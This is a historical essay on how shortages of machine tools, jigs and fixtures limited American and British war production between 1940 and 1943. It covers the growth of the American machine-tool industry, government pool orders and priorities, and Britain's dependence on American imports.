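# Machine tools, jigs and fixtures as the limit on wartime production in the United States and Britain, 1940 to 1943

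## What machine tools, jigs and fixtures do, and why they come first

A machine tool, such as a lathe, milling machine or grinder, is a powered machine that cuts or grinds metal to shape. A factory that makes engines, guns or aircraft in quantity needs hundreds or thousands of them. It also needs tooling, which is equipment specific to each product, to hold parts in place, guide the cutter, press sheet metal into shape and check the result. Between 1940 and 1943 the United States and Britain were short of both, which limited how fast they could turn money and finished designs into weapons.

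Tooling includes fixtures, jigs, dies, gauges and cutting tools, which wear out and need regrinding. A fixture holds a part in position on a machine. A jig does this and also guides the cutting tool, often with a hardened sleeve that the drill passes through. Aircraft builders also use "jig" for a large frame that holds parts in position while workers join them. A die is a shaped block that forms or cuts sheet metal in a press, and a gauge checks whether a part is within its permitted dimensions.

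Without machine tools, jigs and fixtures, a skilled worker has to measure and mark out each piece, then correct it by hand until it fits its neighbours. The American aircraft industry worked roughly this way until 1940, and two planes of the same model differed as any two handmade things do, according to the chapter *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. With tooling, a toolmaker does the careful work once, and less skilled people can then repeat the operation thousands of times.

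### Two parts, from drawing to finished piece

A connecting rod joins an engine's piston to its crankshaft. A hammer stamps its rough shape between dies, and good stamping leaves little metal for machine tools to remove. *The Manufacture of Alloy Stampings* (1936) gives ten thousandths of an inch as the usual machining allowance on aero-engine stampings. The remaining machining is still exacting. The makers of the Bristol Hercules, a British aircraft engine, split the work on its master connecting rod into about 110 simple operations, most of which women or semi-skilled workers could do, as Torque Meter's *Summer 2008 Issue* notes in introducing a 1942 article on the engine.

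A rocker arm, the lever that opens a valve, goes through a shorter series of operations. Thomas Rogan (1942), in *Tank Engines Made on Converted Equipment*, described how his firm, Continental Motors, made them for a seven-cylinder engine that needed fourteen. An operator first drilled most of the metal out of the main hole. The arm then went to an old turret lathe, whose rotating head brings several cutting tools to the work in turn. There the operator bored the hole, widened its mouth, finished the front and rear faces, bevelled the edge and bored the hole again to its final 1.643 inches. A milling machine then shaped the end of the arm and cut a slot for a roller. At each machine, something has to hold every arm in exactly the same position. Afterwards a plug gauge, a short cylinder of known diameter, shows whether the hole is the right size.

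Continental's work on the crankcase, the engine's main casing, shows most clearly how much of the accuracy can come from the holding device. To machine the faces where the cylinders attach, the firm used an upright drill built no later than 1906, which its engineers equipped with an exceptionally heavy fixture. The crankcase slid over a post, a nut pulled it down against rest pins, and another pin through a finished hole fixed its angle. A bearing in the fixture guided the boring bar, so under the strict definition the device was a jig. Rogan called the method "building precision into the fixture". The method had limits, and when the government asked for more engines, Continental kept the old drills for rough cuts and used modern boring machines for finishing.

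A wing rib, which gives the wing its cross-section, needed different equipment. *Airframe Production* (Mensforth, 1946), by an aircraft company director, gives the best account of the process. Draughtsmen drew the rib's curves directly on to metal, a practice called lofting, and copied the lines photographically or by contact to make templates. A router, a small cutter spinning at about 24,000 revolutions a minute, followed a template and cut several sheets at once. Workers drilled the stacked sheets through a steel jig. A press then pushed a thick rubber pad down on each blank, forcing the blank round a punch, often made of compressed wood. Because the rubber took the place of a matching die, the method was cheap. Where quantities justified the expense, metal dies gave a more accurate shape on some curved flanges. For an accurate rib, the factory trimmed the piece, heat-treated it again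 and pressed it a second time, aiming to hold the profile to about 0.010 inch.

The finished rib goes into an assembly jig with the rest of the wing. Alignment is difficult because the points that must line up may be 20 feet or more apart, and several factories may be building the same wing in separate jigs. British firms kept the jigs alike with stiff master copies of the attachment points, or with optical instruments that could detect an error of 0.010 inch at 50 feet.

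Tooling could save a great deal of labour. Stretching machines cut the time to form one kind of curved fuselage member from seven hours by hand to 20 minutes. But a new type of aircraft needed something like 10,000 to 20,000 tools before full production, since Mensforth estimated that an airframe had 5,000 to 10,000 individually tooled parts, with at least two tools for each on average. In Britain these tools cost between £1 million and £3 million a type. By the time the first production aircraft flew, the builder had spent at least three times as much on toolmaking as on making aircraft.

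Engineers tried hard to reduce this burden. They used wooden punches, and they welded jigs, which *Arc-Welded Aircraft Jigs and Fixtures* (1944) recommends as a way to avoid expensive machining on them. Designers could also reduce the need for jigs, and a design checklist in the wartime paper *War Time Problems, Planning, and Performance* included whether the design used as few special jigs and tools as possible. The freedom to rearrange the work varied with the structure. *The Jigging of Modern Airframes* (1941) notes that a jig designer who receives a finished design has more of it on a wing than on a fuselage.

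### Standard and special-purpose machines

Tooling is made for one product, but most machine tools are not, which matters when a war changes what a country needs. A standard machine can carry out its process on many products, within limits of size, while a special-purpose machine serves one kind of product, or even one operation on one part. In *Equipment of Factories*, William Hornby, the British official historian of wartime factories, counted more than twenty main groups of standard machine, from general-purpose lathes to fully automatic ones that work at several points at once. He classed these automatics as standard because they were not tied to a product. However, they needed complicated tooling for each job, and moving one to other work could take a good deal of time.

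Specialised machines raise output per worker. Continental was installing one that would cut four holes in a cylinder head in one cycle and replace nine turret lathes. But specialised machines take longer to develop and build. *Bottlenecks*, an article in Time from the autumn of 1939, gave build times of up to two years for some specialised machine tools. In 1936 the British War Office could state its needs for shell machining mostly in terms of ordinary lathes, and developing complete sets of special shell lathes took nearly three more years. A machine built for one component may also have no further use when the product changes, whereas Continental could move some of its displaced turret lathes to the line that made connecting rods.

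The evidence suggests that American industry relied less on special-purpose machines than its reputation implied. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, compared surveys of the machines installed in the United States and Germany. The American surveys had no category for special-purpose machines, and the vast majority of tools in both countries fitted the ordinary types. A count of machines is an imperfect measure, since one special machine may do the work of nine lathes. In British gun production, special machines made up about a fifth of the machines required, and the standard ones were often harder to get.

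That last point follows from the demand for machine tools, which Hornby called "persistent and specific". It was specific because each production scheme needed certain types of machine in certain proportions, and one type could rarely replace another. Spare lathes, for example, could not make up for a shortage of grinders. Labour was more flexible because most new recruits to war work needed training anyway, and managers could train them for whatever jobs were short of workers. Buildings were more flexible still. A garage or a mill could hold a production line, and the same building could be used again when the product changed, though many such changes meant replacing almost all the machines inside.

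A country could have its full workforce employed and all its buildings in use and still need more machine tools, because designs kept changing. A shortage of workers added to the demand by making labour-saving machines more valuable. Separate programmes also competed for the same types of machine tool. Fuzes, small shells and aircraft engines all needed automatic lathes and centreless grinders, which grind round parts without holding them between centres.

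According to Hornby, a factory to provide 400 aircraft engines (presumably a month, though he does not state the period) needed about £3 million of machine tools at the start. The whole British machine tool industry had produced about £6.5 million worth in 1935. A single engine factory could therefore absorb close to half of a pre-war year's output, though the comparison is rough because prices had risen since 1935.

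### From contract to quantity output

After a government places an order, process planners use the drawings to decide which operations each part needs, in what order, and on which machines. These decisions determine how many machines to buy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory must make 500 engines a month with fourteen rocker arms each, and that a turret lathe takes ten minutes per arm. The 7,000 arms need about 1,170 hours of machine time, so if each lathe runs 400 hours a month, the factory needs three. An automatic machine five times as fast would need about 230 hours, so one would be enough. Continental expected a five- to sixfold gain from the automatic that was to take over the rocker arm.

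Tool design comes next, because a draughtsman cannot draw a fixture until he knows the operation and the machine. Meanwhile the firm orders its machine tools and joins the builders' waiting lists. Toolrooms and outside specialists make the jigs, fixtures, dies and gauges as the drawings reach them. When the machines arrive, fitters install them and set up the tooling, then the factory makes trial parts.

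Trial runs turn up mistakes. According to Mensforth, drawings were often wrong early in the war, and factories relied on sample parts that the experimental shop had altered without correcting the drawing. Factories learned to test the tools for a group of parts together with the assembly fixture that would receive those parts, before releasing any of them for production. Output then rises gradually while the design continues to change. On some types, minor changes and corrections ran to several hundred a week in the early months of production. Any of them might send a planner or a toolmaker back to an earlier step, so the stages overlap a good deal.

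The British Admiralty allowed a lead time (the time from ordering something to having it ready for use) of at least twelve months for each expansion of torpedo production between 1940 and 1942. It had the machine tools in place by the date set for full output, and from September 1941 production followed the plan closely. Hornby credits the early planning. The case is good evidence that a programme could keep to schedule when its machine tools arrived on time.

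When the things a factory needs have different lead times, production cannot start until the last of them arrives. That last input is the pacing item. If a new factory's building will be ready in eight months and its grinding machines will arrive in fourteen, the machines are the pacing item, and production cannot start before month fourteen. Finishing the building three months early would not change that date, but delivering the machines four months early would let production start four months sooner. If the machines were due in six months instead, the building would become the pacing item, and delivering the machines even earlier would not help.

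American officials acted on this logic in August 1940, when a dispute over profits and taxes was holding up aircraft contracts. The Assistant Secretary of War let manufacturers start buying jigs, dies, fixtures, materials and other equipment before they signed. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* adds that these items cost more than the new plant buildings. Before the war, the army had also pressed for "educational orders", small contracts that would let a firm find its tooling problems on an unfamiliar weapon while there was still time to solve them. Congress did not provide generous funds for these orders until 1939, and the air arm received most of its share in 1941.

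Factories needed tooling early, but that does not prove it was always what held up production longest. Mensforth held that British airframe factories always had enough floor space and equipment, and that they ran short first of labour and then of raw materials. But he also wrote that the labour shortage limited how much tooling a firm could complete in a given time. A shortage of toolmakers would therefore be recorded as a labour problem, even though its effect on the assembly line would be a lack of jigs.

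### The two industries in 1939

The firms that had to supply the machines were small, and long experience had made them wary of growth. Time counted some 800 small, family-owned tool builders in the United States after talk of national defence had begun in Washington. In a normal year American industry needed only $100 million to $150 million worth of machine tools. The builders hardly used mass production, and most had little capital for expansion. Their customers had also put off buying new machines. Warner & Swasey, a builder in Cleveland, polled 251 companies and found that 67.3 per cent of their 120,864 machine tools dated from before 1928.

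Large swings in trade help to explain the caution. With 1929 as 100, Ristuccia and Tooze's index of American metalworking output fell to 23 in 1932, recovered to 93 in 1937 and dropped to 61 in 1938. Metalworking firms were the tool builders' customers, and their orders for new machines probably swung even more than their output, because a firm with idle lathes has little reason to buy another. British tool builders' output also swung widely. With 1935 as 100, it fell from 72 in 1930 to 47 in 1933.

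In 1935 the British machine-tool industry had 123 establishments and 21,000 workers, half of them in ten factories. It usually worked a single shift and left many high-output automatic types to American and German builders. By the summer of 1939 rearmament had roughly doubled its output with about 50 per cent more workers, largely by using spare capacity. That left little room for quick expansion when war came, Hornby found, except through longer hours and second shifts, and a second shift needed skilled workers whom the industry did not have.

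British officials had foreseen part of the problem. A government paper had mentioned a possible shortage of jigs, fixtures and gauges for aircraft engines, which the Air Ministry planned to have outside firms, many of them car makers, build in "shadow factories" at public expense. According to Hansard, a member of parliament asked about the paper on 12 November 1936. The minister replied that the shortage would arise only if the scheme involved a good deal of duplication, and that he saw no reason to expect serious delay.

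Demand was far greater in 1940. In May, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. The American aircraft industry had built fewer than 4,000, civil and military combined, in 1938. In Britain, the Ministry of Supply, which bought the army's weapons, estimated that it alone would need about 50,000 machine tools that year. British manufacturers had made 37,000 in 1939, and the air force and navy were asking for machines too.

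## American machine tool builders, 1939 to 1943

American builders sold about $200 million worth of machine tools in 1939, as much as in a good peacetime year. In 1941 they sold nearly four times as much, and output rose again in 1942. Demand grew even faster, and many customers waited a year or more for a machine. In 1943 orders fell because the war factories had most of the machines they needed.

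### Growth from 1939 to 1942

War in Europe started the boom in the American machine tool industry. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1943), the industry had 30,800 wage earners in January 1939 and 46,800 in December, and about four-fifths of the increase came after August. Much of the new demand was foreign. *Time* reported in the spring of 1940 that exports were close to half of production, about twice the normal share.

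In the autumn of 1939 Niles-Bement-Pond, one of the larger builders, moved from an old plant of 23 buildings in Hartford, Connecticut, to a new factory under one roof. By spring 1940 its backlog of unfilled orders had reached $8.7 million, up 400 per cent in a year, and its president was telling customers to wait their turn. The industry as a whole added 30 per cent to its floor space during 1940. Yet by the end of the year the industry's backlog equalled about a year's work at full capacity, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*.

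After the United States entered the war in December 1941, the War Production Board (WPB), the federal agency that directed war industry, wanted $166 million worth of machine tools a month in 1942, or about $2 billion for the year. Deliveries were $100 million a month at the time of Pearl Harbor, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. The builders expected to make $1.5 billion worth for the year, a quarter less than the WPB wanted.

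American builders made a record 30,000 machine tools in October 1942, according to the trade magazine Steel (Penton Publishing, 1942). Rosenblatt (2018), who argues that government guarantees drove the wartime expansion, puts output for the whole year at 307,000, up from 34,000 in 1938. He relies on secondary works, but his annual figure is consistent with the October record, since it implies an average of about 25,600 machines a month.

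The value of output in 1941 is less certain. Time's article of early 1942 put it at $840 million, and the workforce at 110,000, up from 43,000 in 1939. Later that year, Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gave National Machine Tool Builders' Association figures of $450 million for 1940 and $775 million for 1941. The two totals for 1941 may differ because they cover different firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 91,500 wage earners in December 1941, but it left out subcontractors and firms that built machine tools only as a wartime measure. The count of 110,000 probably included some of those firms, and the $840 million may include their output. The association's $775 million is safer because it comes from the builders and belongs to a series that covers several years.

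The table below uses the association's figures, with Time's for 1939. The averages for workers and hours come from the Bureau's monthly counts.

| Year | Output ($ million) | Average number of wage earners | Total hours worked in an average week (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 | 36,600 | 1.57 |
| 1940 | 450 | 56,800 | 2.74 |
| 1941 | 775 | 81,300 | 4.20 |
| 1942 | 1,500 (forecast) | 112,300 | 5.99 |

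From 1939 to 1941, output in dollars grew 3.9-fold, a doubling time of about one year (2 years ÷ log₂ 3.875 = 1.02 years). Time's higher figure for 1941 would shorten this by less than a month. Hours of work grew only 2.7-fold, a doubling time of about 17 months.

The dollar figures are in each year's prices, so they overstate growth if prices rose. Output per hour of work rose 45 per cent, from about $2.44 in 1939 to $3.55 in 1941. Part of this increase probably came from higher prices, and part from subcontractors, whose work added to the value of the finished machines but whose hours the Bureau left out. Longer production runs may also have made the work more efficient, and some machines may have become larger or more complex. Real output doubled in about 12 months if none of the increase came from prices, and in about 17 months if all of it did.

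Rosenblatt's counts of machines for 1938 and 1942 give a doubling time of about 15 months. Counting machines avoids the problem of prices but treats every machine as equal, though in 1952 a machine tool could cost $500 or more than $100,000, according to the Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952). The committee also said that the industry had raised output to more than ten times the pre-war average within three years. That is about right if a normal year's output was worth $150 million and the builders met their forecast for 1942. Compared with 1939, the increase was seven and a half times.

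The industry added about 17,000 wage earners in the year to January 1940, then 22,000, 27,000 and 26,000 in the next three years. The percentage growth rate fell from 56 per cent in the first year to 27 per cent in the last, so no single doubling time fits the whole period. A projection from the early rate would have been far too high by 1943.

### Why the builders expanded slowly

Machine tool builders needed machine tools to expand their own plants. In a hypothetical case, a builder that had 200 machine tools and made 20 a month of the kinds it used would have to keep its entire output for ten months to double its plant from its own production. Builders could expand more gradually, but any lathe they kept could not go to an engine factory.

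American machine tool builders used little mass production themselves. They normally sold too few machines to use some of their own best products economically, according to *1941*, a review of that year's mechanical engineering. They relied on craftsmen who had served long apprenticeships and built much of each machine by hand. *Production Goes to War*, a War Production Board pamphlet, presents this slow, skilled work as necessary for mass production elsewhere.

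There were not enough of these craftsmen. Donald Nelson, who headed the WPB, later wrote that few areas of the country had them (quoted in Rosenblatt). Nelson thought no other shortage had confounded defence production as much as that of machine tools. Builders could train new people but had trouble keeping them. In 1942 they hired about seven workers a month for every hundred on the payroll and lost nearly five. Three of those five quit, and about one more left for other reasons, including military service. A builder had to hire about three people to gain one worker, and experienced men had to spend time teaching recruits who might soon leave.

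Materials were also a problem. The beds and frames of machine tools were usually iron castings, so builders depended on foundries as well as their own shops. Toolmakers also needed surface plates, very flat slabs for checking other surfaces, which craftsmen normally scraped from steel or cast iron. These became almost impossible to buy during the war. American Machinist's *1940s* (2000) tells of a machinist who asked a monument company for a very flat tombstone to use instead. It worked well enough that other toolmakers wanted one, and the sculptor who had supplied it started a company to make granite plates.

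Builders also held back because earlier booms had ended badly. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) index *Machine Tool Shipments Index, Value for United States*, which sets the average for 1922 to 1924 at 100, fell from 285 in 1929 to 38 in 1932, a drop of 87 per cent. An earlier NBER series, *Machine Tool Shipments Index for United States*, fell by 60 per cent between 1907 and 1908. The First World War had left a particularly bad memory because, according to Rosenblatt, builders had put up much of the money for that expansion themselves and had empty plants to pay for when the war ended.

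In the spring of 1940 Time wrote of the industry's "wholesome fear of overexpansion". By the end of the year it was less friendly, reporting that most builders were resisting pressure to expand and would rather ration their customers. *1941* also found some of the best-known builders slow to increase output, though it praised others. Congress's tax on "excess" profits probably added to their caution, and Time thought builders were especially exposed to it because they had so little capital.

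This caution made more sense for a firm than for the country. The government needed the extra capacity for perhaps two or three years, but a builder would own its new plant for much longer. Time magazine wrote in 1942 that if the year's output equalled ten normal years of production, the builders might have little to do until 1954.

### Longer hours, more shifts and outside firms

The quickest remedy was to work longer hours. The industry's average working week rose from 38.1 hours in January 1939 to 48.2 in December, and peaked at 55.0 in January 1942. About 60 per cent of that increase came in 1939, before President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. Longer hours could add little more after that, and the average week fell slightly during 1942 even as the industry kept hiring.

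Unlike a longer week, which got more work from each person, a second shift got more from each machine. That was valuable to builders who were short of machine tools themselves. Two 50-hour shifts keep a lathe busy for 100 hours a week. According to *1941*, the more progressive builders trained enough mechanics to run two or three shifts, and so could send more of their output to arms factories. American Machinist names the Monarch Machine Tool Company as the first in the country to run two shifts for the war.

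It is hard to tell how common full night shifts were. Time reported in the spring of 1940 that nearly all of the industry's 350 plants worked round the clock. But in April 1941 Roosevelt wrote to the heads of the defence production agency to recommend a 24-hour day and a seven-day week, which he would have had little reason to do if most builders were already working at full strength day and night. Many probably ran only a small crew at night.

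Hiring did more than longer hours to raise the total hours worked. In December 1942 the industry's workers put in 6.47 million hours a week, five and a half times as many as in January 1939. Employment had risen fourfold, and the average week was 39 per cent longer. Most of the growth took place at established firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed 61 of them, which had 64 per cent of the industry's wage earners in October 1939 and 67 per cent in April 1943. The Bureau thought this was probably because builders could raise output fastest by using existing plants fully, since new ones were slow and expensive to build.

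Machine tool builders also used other companies' plants by subcontracting. At the end of 1940 William Knudsen, the former head of General Motors who was directing defence production, scolded the builders for subcontracting too little. They did much more of it in 1941. Outside shops made small parts, large assemblies and complete machines. Manufacturers of printing presses and hoists built machine tools, and a General Motors plant used an established builder's designs and casting patterns to build planers, which cut long flat surfaces. These firms already had machine tools and mechanics, so they could add to output without first needing new machines that would otherwise have gone to arms factories.

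Subcontractors contributed roughly $240 million at most, or 31 per cent, of the $775 million total for 1941. This estimate assumes that prices and efficiency did not change between 1939 and 1941, so that the whole 45 per cent rise in output per recorded hour came from subcontractors. Prices and efficiency probably did rise, so the real share was presumably smaller. It could have been larger only if new recruits had made the builders' own workforce much less productive.

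Firms also rebuilt old machines. Machine tools that were 20 to 40 years old could do useful work again with new bearings and gears, resurfaced beds and electric motors, though they did not match modern ones. The most ambitious example in *1941* is a lathe with a 20-foot bed, to which its rebuilders added four more sections of the same length. A shipyard used the resulting 100-foot lathe to turn propeller shafts.

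### Fewer models and longer runs

Builders could also save time by making fewer models. A shop that makes ten lathes of each of two models has to design, set up and learn two jobs, and neither run may be long enough to justify special tooling. If it makes 200 of one model, it can build fixtures for the parts and give each worker a narrower task. The Office of Production Management (OPM), which the WPB later replaced, encouraged outside firms to build well-known designs partly for this reason. New firms then had a proven machine to copy, and the original builder's engineers did not have to design another.

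*1941* noted that arms makers were largely using standard types and existing designs. Some builders reached very high output with these machines. *American Machinist* records that Cincinnati Machine made 1,000 machine tools in four weeks, a company record. That would have been nearly 4 per cent of national output at the industry's best monthly rate. Longer runs probably helped, but so did extra shifts and new workers, and their effects are difficult to separate.

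Concentration could not go very far, because some arms factories needed new designs. In 1941 builders brought out special lathes for shells, new gear-making machines and thread grinders. The aircraft engine industry needed hundreds of special-purpose machines to change from small batches to mass production. Rosenblatt quotes an example that George Johnson, president of the builders' association, gave in October 1942. One new machine drilled and finished a set of holes in an aluminium crankcase in 23 minutes, down from two hours and 12 minutes. Such a machine helped the engine factory a lot, but the tool builder had to use its engineers' time on a design that it might sell to very few customers.

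### Pool orders and government finance

A builder that made machine tools ahead of orders had to buy materials and pay wages before it knew who would buy them. An aircraft company might not order machine tools until it had a contract for aircraft. If both waited, the arms programme lost months. The government solved this problem with pool orders, which let builders start work before anyone knew the final buyer.

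The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body that financed war factories, ran the system. By Rosenblatt's account, it paid builders 30 per cent of a machine's price in advance, which covered the cost of starting work. It pooled orders nationally, so that a machine begun without a customer could go to an arms factory when one needed it. The government bore the risk that nobody would want the machine. The corporation also worked with the army and navy to make sure builders were paid promptly.

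Rosenblatt writes that the corporation lent the industry $284 million in 1941, $1.3 billion in 1942 and $223 million in 1943. These sums look too large to be advances. At 30 per cent of each order, $1.3 billion would have supported about $4.3 billion of orders, nearly three times what the builders expected to make in 1942. The sums are more likely the full value of the orders, perhaps including other purchases of machine tools. Even if so, the government had underwritten a very large part of the industry's production by 1942.

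Output more than doubled between 1939 and 1940, but pool orders cannot explain this first stage of growth, because Rosenblatt's figures for the corporation begin in 1941. Pool orders probably mattered more in the next two years, when builders had to commit to making machines for factories that did not yet exist. It is hard to say how many months the orders saved, because builders were also adding shifts and subcontractors.

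The corporation dealt with the fear of empty plants in a similar way. It paid for 35 new machine tool plants and leased them to companies, which kept the profits and could buy the plant when the emergency ended. A company that preferred to build its own defence plant could write off the cost against tax at 20 per cent a year instead of the usual 5 per cent. On a new $1 million plant, it could deduct $200,000 a year from taxable profits instead of $50,000, and so recover more of the cost while the wartime orders lasted.

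These arrangements protected builders against unsold machines and idle buildings, but they probably made the postwar glut of used machines larger by helping the industry increase output.

### Who got the machines

In 1940 the builders could still largely choose their customers. They supplied aircraft and gun factories but also equipped car makers for new models. By spring, car companies were placing large orders for the 1941 model year, and these orders competed with the arms programme for the same workshops.

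Early in 1941 Edward Stettinius, the OPM's priorities director, sent the builders what he called a request to restrict civilian deliveries from 2 March. In effect, Time wrote, "the butter business must stop". The restriction could send more machines to arms factories at once, without any new plant or workers. But officials could divert no more than the civilian share of deliveries, and they could do so only once. The restriction also did not cover machines that car companies already had, and those companies kept making passenger cars until February 1942.

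The government still used preference ratings to choose between military customers. If two factories wanted the same type of grinder, the builder served the one with the higher rating first. By 1942 the rules had grown to include several types of orders, which the War Production Board's *Priorities, Orders in Force* (1942) lists by letter. "P" orders gave manufacturers ratings for materials and parts, and "E" orders controlled the distribution of equipment, including machine tools. Mason Britton, a former publisher of American Machinist, worked out the priorities system for machine tools. According to the magazine, he found that officials were convinced the country needed new plants but were generally unaware that the buildings would be worthless without machine tools.

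Priority ratings could put orders in a sensible sequence, but they could not make an overloaded builder work faster. Ratings also become less useful as more orders receive high ones, since the builder must then choose among them. Each builder specialised in certain types of machine, so one might have a long queue of urgent orders while another was catching up. In December 1942, the magazine Steel reported plans to rearrange builders' schedules and even out their backlogs. In September 1943, the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that some branches of the industry still had heavy backlogs while many other plants were turning to munitions.

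Officials had less control over machines that firms already owned. In August 1942 the trade publisher Surplus Record (1942) complained that some companies were holding back critical machine tools while other war contractors searched for them. Government agencies could requisition machines, but the publisher thought they were reluctant to do so in the worst cases, even as they put pressure on small manufacturers with idle tools. This is weak evidence of how common hoarding was, because the publisher had a commercial interest in used machines changing hands and did not name the firms. But firms did have good reason to hoard, since one that gave up a spare grinder and later won a contract that needed one might have to wait many months for another.

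### The decline in 1943

The shortage eased quickly once the new factories had their machines. An arms factory buys most of its machine tools before production starts, then needs only replacements and additions. For example, if arms factories were adding 200,000 machines a year and stopped expanding, those orders would disappear, even if the factories kept producing weapons at a record rate.

American Machinist dates the peak of machine tool output to 1942, whereas aircraft production peaked in 1944, at more than 96,000 planes. According to Time magazine, most of the weapons in use in 1942 came from plants that opened in 1941, with machine tools ordered late in 1940. By the same reckoning, machine tools made in 1942 would produce weapons for use in late 1943 or 1944, and those made later would have less time to affect the war.

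In 1943 the WPB announced that the country "at last has the machine tools and capital equipment it needs". The clearest sign of a collapse in orders is that the Defense Plant Corporation's financial support for the industry fell by 83 per cent from 1942 to 1943, according to Rosenblatt, though his figures are hard to interpret. Employment peaked at 122,600 in January and had fallen only 3 per cent, to 118,800, by April. Many plants were switching to munitions, so they could keep their workers busy as tool orders fell.

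The industry also shrank with few layoffs. In April 1943 builders laid off about one worker in 400, while nearly four in every hundred quit. Hiring had slowed to 4.4 per hundred workers, which was no longer enough to replace everyone who left.

The builders were right to fear a glut. They had made about 800,000 machine tools during the war, according to American Machinist, and some 300,000 surplus machines came on to the market afterwards. In the Senate committee's report, industry spokesmen said the "violent depression" that followed had left builders unable to meet the demands of the Korean War in 1950 without substantial help.

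## Britain's machine tool supply and its dependence on America

British firms made 37,000 machine tools in 1939 and 95,788 in 1942. From 1939 through 1942 the United States sent Britain about 97,500 machine tools, roughly one for every three that British firms made, while its own builders were expanding even faster than Britain's. The American machines mattered out of proportion to their number because many were high-output types that British builders made in small quantities or not at all.

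*From Pearl Harbor to Victory in Europe*, a chapter in the official history of British war production, gives the yearly figures. The last column shows the American share of the two sources of supply combined and excludes exports and other imports.

| Year | British output (machines) | Supplies from the United States (machines) | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 37,000 | 8,364 | 18% |
| 1940 | 62,000 | 33,111 | 35% |
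| 1941 | 80,927 | 32,044 | 28% |
| 1942 | 95,788 | 24,023 | 20% |
| 1943 | 76,208 | 20,514 | 21% |

Counted in machines, British output grew 2.6-fold from 1939 to 1942, doubling about every 26 months (3 years ÷ log₂ 2.589 = 2.19 years). American output doubled about every 15 months between 1938 and 1942. But the Americans started from a slump, whereas British builders had already roughly doubled their output since 1935 and used up most of their spare capacity. British growth slowed every year, from 68 per cent in 1940 to 31 per cent in 1941 and 18 per cent in 1942.

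The American share in 1940 and 1941 was probably a little higher than the table shows, because the import figures for those years left out more of the cheap bench machines than later figures did. Hornby put imports at a third or more of total supplies in those two years, compared with 31 per cent in the table for the two years combined.

### Machines that Britain did not make

Britain depended most on America for machines that made parts by the thousand. The next table compares British output in 1942, the industry's best year, with the largest number that the United States supplied in any one year, usually 1940 or 1941.

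| Type | British output, 1942 | Peak yearly supply from the United States | American supply as a percentage of British output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic lathes | 1,087 | 2,702 | 249% |
| Gear-cutting machines | 505 | 535 | 106% |
| Boring machines | 989 | 1,024 | 104% |
| Grinding machines | 11,903 | about 11,000 | 92% |
| Milling machines | 10,196 | 6,807 | 67% |

The peak American supply of turret lathes and vertical drills was also about twice British output or more. These comparisons understate Britain's dependence on American machines, because British builders were making fewer machines in 1940 and 1941, when most of the American ones arrived.

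Each group had further gaps. British firms made plenty of milling machines, for example, but several kinds came only from abroad. In 1941 officials listed more than twenty types of machine tool for which Britain depended completely or almost completely on imports. It was similarly dependent for nearly all the highly specialised machines for large-scale production.

Many schemes for making fuzes got all their automatic lathes from the United States, along with at least half of their machines of many other types. Suppose a fuze factory imports only 20 of its 200 machines, all of them American automatic lathes. If the other 180 machines depend on parts made on those lathes, the factory cannot reach its planned output without the imports.

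Some of the dependence came from preference or efficiency. British car makers had bought American machines for years and often wanted them even when a British firm made something similar. In other cases a British machine could do the work, but much more slowly and with more skilled operators. Hornby concluded that without imports Britain would have had to abandon many production programmes and replan others at a much lower level. That seems right for fuzes and small arms, which needed large numbers of American machines. It is less certain for products that factories could make on ordinary lathes, though slower machines would have used up scarce skilled labour.

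British builders started to make substitutes for some of the missing types, but they made few of them until after the worst of the shortage. In December 1942 they were producing about 66 machines a month of major types not previously made in Britain, less than 1 per cent of the country's monthly output. They planned to reach 250 a month.

### The decision to rely on imports

Britain had bought specialised machine tools from the United States since at least 1855, when the government used them to equip its small arms factory at Enfield. By 1937 Germany had 48 per cent of world trade in machine tools, the United States 35 per cent and Britain about 7 per cent. British builders had paid little attention to specialised machines for making cars and other light engineering products, because the home market for such machines was small. World demand for a few types was barely enough for one maker.

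In 1936 government officials told the machine tool builders' trade association that rearmament would require at least £11 million worth of machine tools for the three armed services within two and a half years. This was about £4.4 million a year, roughly two-thirds of what British firms had produced in 1935, and they normally exported about a third of their output. But the government did not want rearmament to hold back the recovery of civil industry or the growth of exports, and the Board of Trade was particularly anxious for the builders to keep exporting the same share of their output.

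In July 1936 the government and the builders agreed to increase imports of machine tools by letting more in free of duty. Until late in 1935, officials had waived the duty only for types that no British firm made. They now also waived it when British builders quoted long delivery times. Machines admitted for this reason made up nearly half of the duty-free imports by value in 1937 and 1938.

The arrangement suited the builders, who valued foreign orders as protection against slumps at home. The merchants who imported machine tools fully endorsed it, according to Lloyd Jones and Lewis in their study of the British industry from 1935 to 1940. Some leading builders were also leading importers. In August 1940 a member of parliament asked what share of American machines passed through one of them, Alfred Herbert. The minister confirmed that the firm was a large importer but declined to give figures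 (Hansard 1940).

Britain's machine tool imports rose from 7,765 tons in 1935 to 31,591 tons in 1937. Their share of the machine tools available in Britain, by value, rose from 30 to 43 per cent, though foreign machines were also more expensive. Exports, which the policy was supposed to protect, fell for two years and then more than doubled in 1938, largely because of orders from the Soviet Union. By then Britain was exporting almost as many tons as it imported.

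The policy made sense in peacetime because British factories got efficient machines quickly and British builders kept their foreign customers. But it also weakened the builders' incentive to develop the types Britain lacked while they still had a few years to do so, and it relied on suppliers that a war could cut off. According to Hansard (1939), the United States provided 52 per cent of Britain's machine tool imports by value in 1938, and Germany provided 27 per cent. Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia supplied some of the rest, and by the summer of 1940 Germany controlled all four.

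In 1936 the former prime minister David Lloyd George proposed that the state make machine tools itself, and in May 1939 a Labour MP, Ellis Smith, called for shadow factories to produce them (Hansard, 1939). The government did neither before the war. It began to reconsider its export policy in the spring of 1939, when a larger army programme ended hopes of meeting the year's demand. But suddenly restricting exports might have caused trouble with the Soviet Union, and war broke out before officials had finished looking into the question.

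Exports then fell from 27,453 tons in 1939 to 7,344 in 1941. This released about 20,000 tons a year for British factories, while imports rose by about 46,000 tons, to 77,658. After France fell in June 1940, Britain also took over many American machines that French factories had ordered. *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, an earlier chapter of the official history, describes American supplies in this period as mainly food, raw materials and machine tools. The British government was not yet asking the United States for a large share of Britain's weapons.

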